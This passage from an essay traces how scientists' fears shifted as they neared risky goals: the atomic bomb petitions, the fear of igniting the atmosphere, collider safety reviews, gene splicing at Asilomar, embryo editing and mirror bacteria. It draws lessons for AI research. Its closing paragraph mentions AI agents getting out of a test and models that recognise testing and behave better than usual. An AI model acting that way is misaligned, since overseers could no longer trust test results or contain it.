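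Szilard meanwhile circulated a petition to President Truman. The 3 July version, reproduced in Szilard's *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war" and got 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard then rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. As with the AI letters, the milder request got more signatures, though only 11 more.

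*False Dissenters* (American Diplomacy, 2001) is therefore right to object to the belief, which it traces to Compton, that Franck's committee and Szilard's petitioners opposed any atomic attack. Most of them wanted conditions on an attack. The first version of the petition left open an attack in a later phase of the war, which explains how 59 people could sign it when only 19 voted against any military use.

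About twenty of the signers were listed as physicists, including the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, and about as many as chemists. At least 12 worked in biology or health, which at this laboratory meant studying what radiation does to the body. These health and biology staff were the closest thing the project had to safety researchers, so their signatures are weaker evidence that building the bomb made people worry about it. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee signed, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson. The other five may have preferred a political argument to a moral one, or a confidential report to a public stand.

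In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues at other sites that, unlike Germans under Hitler, they could protest without risking their lives or liberty. Signing the petition still carried some risk. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, concludes that the lists were probably meant for retaliation.

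### Why Los Alamos was quieter

According to Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project made material for the bombs, also held meetings and signed a petition. Robert Wilson, a physicist at Los Alamos, later said he had called a meeting there about the bomb's effect on civilisation. But the meeting led to nothing like the Franck Report or the Chicago petition.

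The simplest explanation is lack of time. Teller (1983), in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, says that the Chicago scientists had finished their work some months earlier and so had time to think about politics and morals. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) also attributes their second thoughts to time and distance. At Los Alamos, people were racing to assemble the bombs. Shortly before he died, Richard Feynman told the BBC that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

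Secrecy explains less of the difference. Groves tried to keep each scientist to a single task, and most of them did not know who the target was. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that he had believed it was Germany until the German surrender. He was amazed to learn that officials had already discussed bombing a Japanese fleet in May 1943. Such secrecy helps explain why scientists everywhere were slow to object. But Oppenheimer had won fairly open discussion inside Los Alamos, so its scientists knew more about the weapon than those in Chicago. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, the scientists at Los Alamos should have protested first.

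J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, helped keep the Chicago petition from spreading there. Szilard sent it to Edward Teller, who consulted Oppenheimer before acting on it. According to Teller, Oppenheimer said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that wise people in Washington would make the right decisions. Teller did not circulate the petition. He learned years later that Oppenheimer had just been giving political advice himself, on a panel with Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence that advised the government on 16 June. Atomic Archive's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) records that the four wanted to tell the Allies about the bomb before it was used, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

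Teller said in 1983 that he had been inclined to sign Szilard's petition, which makes Oppenheimer's influence sound decisive, but his reply to Szilard from July 1945 is better evidence of what he thought at the time. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he told Szilard that he was "not really convinced" by his objections, and that using the bomb in combat might even help by showing everyone that another war would be fatal. He also admitted that he had joined the project because the problems interested him, and that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". Teller may have written with Oppenheimer in mind, since Army censors read the mail and he sent Oppenheimer a copy. But his later recollections have problems too. Restricted Data's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) notes that he sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, and quotes a historian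 who called this history "truthy".

Oppenheimer and Teller decided whether their colleagues at Los Alamos saw Szilard's petition. In Granovetter's model, a protest can fail because one person near the start does not join, so the others' silence doesn't show that they agreed with Oppenheimer. Szilard had been worrying about the bomb for 12 years, and without unusual people like him and Franck, Chicago might have looked much more like Los Alamos.

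Germany's defeat can't explain the contrast between the sites because the news reached all of them, though it did make protest easier to justify. The kind of people who worked at Los Alamos can't explain much of it either, because many of them were speaking out by the autumn. They formed an association after the war to deal with the political problems of atomic energy. Oppenheimer addressed it on 2 November 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, in a speech the laboratory has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He introduced himself as "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in". By then the rush was over, the bomb was public knowledge, and two cities had been destroyed. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, but the delay supports the view that work and secrecy had held back the debate.

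### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 a government board held hearings on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, partly because he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build it, some of them because such a weapon might kill without limit. Early in 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He explained to the board that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

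If Oppenheimer was right, researchers would worry most just after reaching the goal, when curiosity no longer drives them and debate can no longer stop the work. This fits the colleagues who told Rotblat that the debate should wait until after the test. Hinton echoed Oppenheimer's remark in 2015 when he told Bostrom why he did his research.

Oppenheimer objected to the hydrogen bomb when nobody knew how to build it and gave way when somebody did, so getting closer reduced his opposition. In Miller's terms, the new design made the goal more attractive without making it less frightening. But Oppenheimer gave this account while defending himself against a suspicion of disloyalty, and it suited him to say that his doubts had been partly technical and had ended once the technical problem was solved.

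Oppenheimer's remark that scientists argue about what to do with an invention only after it succeeds technically is half true of the atomic bomb. He told the board that he did not think anyone had opposed making it, which is close to the truth if one leaves out Rotblat. But Bohr put his fears of an arms race to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, and Franck's committee finished its report five weeks before the test. These scientists were arguing about what to do with the bomb before it had been shown to work, though mostly from places where they no longer had to produce it.

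### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Another fear shrank as the work advanced. In 1942 Teller calculated that the heat of an atomic bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. In an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said he did not believe it "from the first minute". He found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely.

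Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report. The reaction can spread only if heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They calculated the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor. If it is above one, the reaction dies out. They found that losses always exceeded gains, even under what they called "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen fuses. But the ratio fell as the starting temperature rose, and its lowest value was only about 1.6, according to the summary quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

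The margin of 1.6 applied only at more than 100 billion degrees, and heating the air that much would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, far beyond anything then planned. Even then, the three physicists expected the air to lose further energy through a process the ratio left out. They still thought more work "highly desirable", as Restricted Data points out, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

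Bethe had a simpler reason for confidence. In an essay that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has since reprinted, Bethe (2020) argued that nuclear reactions should be rarer in the air around an atomic bomb than in the centres of ordinary stars, because the stars are far hotter, at around 20 million degrees.

Compton gave a very different impression. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not find how anyone might have calculated this figure, since the 1946 report contains no probability. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Compton,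 one of the project's leaders, was apparently prepared to accept a risk that the physicists who had done the calculations did not think existed.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, was built to recreate a form of matter that filled the early universe, and it started up in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, followed in 2008, and four years later physicists there found the Higgs boson, which they had sought for decades. As both machines neared completion, some members of the public feared that they would destroy the Earth, and opponents of the LHC went to court to stop it. Judging from what physicists said and did, rather than from a survey, most seem to have felt only excitement.

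The disaster that RHIC's reviewers studied most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter made partly of particles called strange quarks. For the disaster to happen, such matter would have to be stable, negatively charged lumps of it would have to hold together, and the collider would have to be able to make them. A lump would then have to survive being slowed by the matter around it and fuse with ordinary nuclei, growing until it consumed the planet. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, writes that experts generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

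Two groups of physicists also used evidence from nature to put an upper limit on the risk. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like RHIC's could make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made one long ago, and it would have destroyed the Moon. One group, led by Wit Busza, used the Moon's survival. The other, led by Arnon Dar, used the number of exploding stars astronomers see, since strangelets would also destroy stars. Dar's group concluded that the chance of disaster during RHIC's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million.

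The argument has a gap because a collider does not exactly reproduce a cosmic-ray collision. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, whereas one made in a collider could be nearly still. The groups therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets form and move. For the LHC, where the main fear was microscopic black holes, reviewers addressed a similar gap by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole.

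Kent mainly objected to how the reviewers interpreted their numbers. Dar's group wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. The limit was 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run, which adds up to 1 over 50 million such runs, so it did not rule out destroying the Earth at some point in that time. Busza's group at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they dropped the phrase and no longer tried to say what risk was acceptable. Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population. Even Dar's limit allowed for an expected 120 deaths, which he thought too many for a physics experiment. He argued that, by the standards applied to radiation, the chance of catastrophe should be no more than about 1 in a thousand trillion per year.

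These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent did not argue that the collider was dangerous. But his criticism shows that physicists close to an experiment can be careless in reassuring people about it. He wanted experts with no stake in the result to take part, and everyone to agree on an acceptable risk well before the machine was ready. The colliders are good evidence that researchers can approach a long-sought goal without alarm, but researchers who are calm and right about the physics can still reason badly about the risk.

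### What nearness explains

The timing of the Chicago protests alone doesn't show whether the approach of the bomb or the defeat of Germany prompted them, because the first test, on 16 July, came only ten weeks after the German surrender. The people who worried earlier are more informative. Rotblat left the project when the German bomb had ceased to be a threat but the American one was still months from a test. Bohr feared an arms race in 1944, and Szilard had feared the bomb itself since before anyone could have built it. They judged the danger by thinking about what a working bomb would lead to, which they could do however far off it was.

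The approach of the bomb test did affect when people acted. Gest relates that Szilard began drafting his petition after telephone calls to Los Alamos were stopped, which led him to guess that a test was close. A decision about Japan would follow, so anyone who wanted to influence it had to speak then. The deadline seems to have led people to voice their worries more than it created them. Close involvement in the work had the opposite effect, because the busiest people had the least time to object. The Chicago scientists also had little power to halt the project, unlike the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss their own experiments.

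As physicists got closer to their goal, they also had a reason to check their fears, and what they found determined whether they kept worrying. They could compare a bomb with a star, or a collider with a cosmic ray, because similar events already occurred in nature. Franck's committee had no such comparison for an arms race. AI researchers lack one too, and Pachocki says they have no good theory of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. So they might be reassured as they get closer, but only by observing what the models do, not by a calculation like Konopinski's.

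## Parallels in biology: gene splicing, embryo editing and mirror life

Biologists have had more power than the Chicago physicists over the dangers they feared, because those dangers would come from experiments in their own laboratories. In 1974 some of them asked their colleagues to hold back from splicing genes, in 2015 from editing human embryos, and in 2024 from building mirror-image bacteria. What they warned about was already possible in a few laboratories in 1974, less than four years away in 2015, and probably at least ten years away in 2024.

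### A phone call about a tumour virus

Gene splicing, also called recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial DNA to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As the bacteria multiplied, they would copy the virus's genes for her to study.

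Mertz described the plan that June on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, knew that SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and he feared that bacteria carrying its genes might escape and spread cancer. He phoned Berg and told him to stop. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

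More than thirty years later, Berg told Discover magazine that he had been annoyed at first and had told Pollack to go to hell. But he asked other scientists for their views, realised he couldn't be certain the experiment was safe, and postponed it. His group joined the two kinds of DNA that October but didn't put the product into a living cell.

Mertz had been uneasy about genetic engineering before she began. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which draws on a 1977 interview with her, she had reassured herself that putting DNA into a bacterium was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes". But Pollack objected to the experiment she was about to do, and she gave it up. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and used it to make the hybrid molecules. Putting them into bacteria could have made her the first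 person to clone a gene, but when someone at a meeting asked whether she had done so, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser.

In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any virus they worked with caused cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the several million people who received them showed no obvious change in cancer rates. Andrew Lewis, one of the most cautious virologists there, said people felt less concerned afterwards.

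### The 1974 moratorium

That spring Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, took the step Mertz had avoided, but with less alarming material. They joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic. *E. coli* took up the combined plasmid and copied it. When Boyer described this at a conference in June, somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two young researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them.

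By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had made bacteria copy frog DNA, working with Boyer and Cohen. If frog genes could be copied this way, genes from a cancer virus probably could be too. Yi thinks this result helped bring about the moratorium.

The Academy asked Berg for advice, and he gathered a small group of leading molecular biologists. In July 1974 they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Their appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), had eleven signatories, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They were capability researchers at the top of their field, and two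 of them had just made the technique work. Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists objected to it.

### Asilomar, 1975

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, returned to Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause. In *Money and murder*, Cobb (2025) describes them as excited about the discoveries and drugs the technique might bring, but terrified of accidentally creating a disease. Miller's theory predicts this mixture of attraction and fear when people are close to a goal.

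By then some of the signers had stopped worrying. On the second day Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. There was little new evidence, because the scientists had agreed not to do the experiments that could have shown whether the technique was dangerous.

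The organisers proposed matching the precautions to the guessed danger. Scientists would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside. On the last morning, most participants raised their hands for this plan. Four or five voted against it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the plan into guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

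### How the worry faded

Public alarm grew while many scientists were becoming calmer. Several cities held hearings on whether to allow the research. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate it, none of which became law, and an environmental group asked a court to stop it. Many biologists now worried more about what politicians would do than about the bacteria. Distillations quotes Watson calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

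Meanwhile, evidence accumulated that the research was safer than scientists had feared. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. They concluded that K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection earlier.

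Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also tested the danger directly for the NIH, putting the genes of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* in a high-security laboratory and exposing mice to the bacteria. Opponents sued to prevent the experiment, but the NIH won in March 1978. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. By then biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so most would not work in bacteria unless they were altered.

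The NIH relaxed its rules at the start of 1979, and then further in several steps. About 80 percent of studies used *E. coli* K-12, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). The NIH lowered the precautions for some of these studies in January 1980 and exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines in July 1981. That year David Baltimore, who had signed the moratorium letter, and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions the NIH funded.

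### Evidence or interests

Berg and Singer think the scientists who saw no danger were right. By 1995 biologists had done millions of gene-splicing experiments without any documented harm to public health. They had also learned that genes sometimes move between species in nature, which is reassuring in the same way as the cosmic-ray evidence about colliders.

But nobody knew in 1979 how the next 16 years would go. Fredrickson similarly argues that it is unfair to judge the Asilomar participants by a safety record they could not have foreseen. In 1979 biologists had the Falmouth review, the first results with mice and the discovery about animal genes. These were good reasons to relax the rules for K-12, but weaker ones for other organisms.

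Scientists also had a growing financial interest in fewer rules. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, four months after the named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, signed the moratorium letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Several teams were soon racing to make bacteria produce insulin, and one in San Francisco used a plasmid before the NIH certified it. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Yi argues that efforts to promote deregulation and private ownership contributed to the relaxation of the rules.

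It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from which rules the NIH relaxed, because K-12 was both the best-studied strain and the one most laboratories wanted to use. The timing is more helpful, because Watson and Cohen voted against the Asilomar plan two years before the Falmouth review, so that review can't have changed their minds. Cohen was an inventor on the pending patent application, although he said he would not profit from it personally. Watson directed a laboratory that studied tumour viruses, and he later complained to Web of Stories that the rules had delayed work on cancer viruses for four years. Interests may therefore explain why some people stopped worrying early, though both men could also have thought the danger small from the start.

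Evidence better explains why the worry did not come back. Genentech's success also counts against the idea that companies needed looser rules, because it won the race to make human insulin while the rules were still strict. The guidelines were strictest for DNA taken from animals, because it might contain unknown viruses, so Genentech had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch.

### Editing human embryos

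At Asilomar in 1975, Baltimore told participants that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of people. Berg and Singer explain that this was partly because time was short and partly because the subject was so speculative and "certainly not imminent". In 1995 they still thought that nobody should consider changing genes that pass to future generations without proof of a medical benefit and complete safety.

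In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR–Cas9, part of a bacterial defence against viruses, to cut DNA at a chosen place. The technique made editing genes much easier. Most uses affect only the person treated, but if doctors edited an embryo, the child could pass the change to its descendants.

Doudna described her growing unease in an essay for Nature in 2015 and in her 2017 book *A Crack in Creation*, written with Samuel Sternberg. By the spring of 2014 she was losing sleep. Earlier that year scientists in China had reported the birth of monkeys whose genes they had edited as embryos, and she wondered how long it would be before somebody tried it with people. She also dreamed that Adolf Hitler wanted her to explain the technology to him. Her worry seems to have grown because a once-remote use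 was suddenly close. She wrote both accounts after she had begun to lead the public discussion, so hindsight may have made the story neater.

In January 2015 Doudna met Berg, Baltimore and others in California's Napa Valley. Eighteen people, including all three, published a call for restraint in Science that March. They strongly discouraged anyone from using embryo editing to make a baby while its risks and ethics were under discussion. A week earlier, in Nature, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues had suggested a voluntary moratorium on changing human genes in ways that children would inherit. Restraint suited the business of Lanphier's company, Sangamo, which was developing treatments that edit patients' cells. He and his colleagues had ethical and safety objections, but they also said that a public outcry over embryo editing could hold back such treatments.

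*Trust in Science* compares these events with those of the 1970s, when private conversations also led to a published warning and then to a larger conference. But this time the restraint ended when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019 Charpentier, Berg and 16 others, but not Doudna, called in *Nature* for a fixed-term worldwide moratorium on making genetically edited children while countries agreed on rules.

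Biologists became calmer once they began splicing genes, because they could watch what the bacteria did. The birth of the gene-edited twins provided much less reassurance. An unintended change may make a healthy baby ill decades later, or affect that baby's own children, and one healthy birth is little evidence that the next will be healthy. He Jiankui, who edited the twins as embryos, had also shown that one determined scientist could go ahead while everyone else held back.

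### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things all build their proteins and DNA from the same forms, but chemists can make the opposite ones. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, but some synthetic biologists wanted to, partly because it might produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

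On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in Science against making mirror bacteria. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group "had spent years working toward" the technology. The group thought scientists could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years. They feared that immune systems and natural enemies might not recognise it, so it could spread largely unchecked among people, animals and plants. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their conclusion that, without compelling evidence of safety, such organisms "should not be created".

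The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists discussed their plans with people in other fields. The organism had not suddenly come within reach. The synthetic biologists knew how to make the molecules, but immunologists and ecologists knew more about what might happen if a mirror bacterium escaped. One co-author, the Yale immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that an escape "could be devastating for the entire world". Pollack had similarly seen a danger in Berg's experiment that Berg had overlooked. But experts from other fields can also reduce worry, as in 1977, when experts on infection helped to calm the molecular biologists.

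The authors checked their worries fairly quietly before publishing the warning. Until then, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, increasingly concerned scientists had mostly discussed the problem privately in small meetings. The authors published a 299-page technical report along with the paper, far more information than the 1974 signers had.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the alarm is excessive. In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* he says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science", and he considers a broad moratorium on early research premature. Tight restrictions would affect his own work, but his argument that mirror organisms are a long way off is reasonable, and the 38 authors also thought that one was at least ten years away. Zhu and the 38 authors disagree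 more about how early in the process scientists should stop.

That question was still open in 2026. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who co-wrote the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria. But the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards them. Both could be right if researchers are making some of the parts without intending to make a whole cell. The WHO considers mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins possible key steps towards mirror life, so a ban on only the finished organism might come too late.

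The proposals so far rely heavily on scientists and funders to restrain themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary promises not to make mirror bacteria, which could make later government action easier. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders have refused to fund work aimed at mirror organisms. Mirror bacteria are probably easier to give up than gene splicing or AI, because few careers and no large industry depend on them yet.

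### Cases chosen because someone warned

These three cases can't show how often researchers become worried as they approach a goal, because historians remember them for the warnings. Suppose that researchers in 100 fields come close to a major goal, and that those in five of the fields raise an alarm. Someone who studies only those five will find worried researchers every time and may conclude that getting close causes worry, even though researchers in the other 95 got just as close without raising an alarm.

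The missing cases include dangerous technologies as well as harmless ones. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930 because they seemed much safer than the poisonous gases already in use. Nobody realised they could damage the ozone layer until two university chemists worked it out in 1974, about the same time Berg's group called for its moratorium. The inventors had reached their goal more than forty years earlier without worrying about ozone. Berg and Singer noted that governments sometimes regulate environmental hazards only after dramatic harm.

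Gene splicing is also unusually well documented. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, calls genetic engineering possibly "the best documented technology ever to emerge from a laboratory". Mertz's early doubts are known partly because she gave an oral history interview in 1977. Students in less documented fields may have had similar doubts that nobody recorded.

A fairer test would start with a list of breakthroughs chosen for some other reason, such as having won a Nobel prize, and then look for signs of worry in letters and notebooks from the years before each one. The famous cases are still useful for studying when and why existing worry rises or falls.

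### When worry rose and fell

| | Gene splicing | Human embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early private worry | 1971 | By spring 2014 | Before December 2024 |
| Main public call for restraint | July 1974 | March 2015 | December 2024 |
| Goal reached | Spring 1973 | Births announced November 2018 | Not yet |
| Public call compared with goal | About a year after | Over three and a half years before | Probably at least ten years before |
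| Worry afterwards | Fell among scientists as evidence grew | Renewed by the births | Continuing in 2026 |

In each case, researchers became worried when they could connect their work to a specific harm, and the worry did not peak at any particular distance from the goal. Pollack pointed out a harm to Berg, the edited monkeys made Doudna think of human babies, and people in other fields explained to synthetic biologists how a mirror bacterium might spread. Researchers sometimes saw the harm because they were getting closer to the goal, as Doudna did, but a conversation with the right expert could show it to them decades early.

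Scientists probably worried most about gene splicing after the first experiments had worked but before many laboratories had used the technique. They knew then that it was powerful but had little experience of what it would do. Worry about AI may not follow the same course, because gene splicing could be tried safely on a small scale, an advantage that many dangerous technologies lack.

Rowe and Martin could put a virus's genes into weakened bacteria, keep them in a secure laboratory and see whether mice fell ill. If the bacteria had proved dangerous, the scientists could have destroyed them. The result was informative because the bacteria were much like those that might escape from an ordinary laboratory. Embryo editing can be tested this way only in part. Scientists can study edited embryos in a dish, but they can't learn how editing will affect a person's whole life without letting a child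 be born. With mirror life, scientists can safely test separate molecules, but they can't test even one living mirror bacterium without creating the thing they fear.

AI researchers can run small trials, and they have one advantage over biologists because they can put exact copies of a model through thousands of situations. But testing a model too weak to escape human control can't show whether a stronger one would try. A stronger model may be able to get out of the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. *E. coli* couldn't do either on purpose, so biologists had less reason to doubt a good result.
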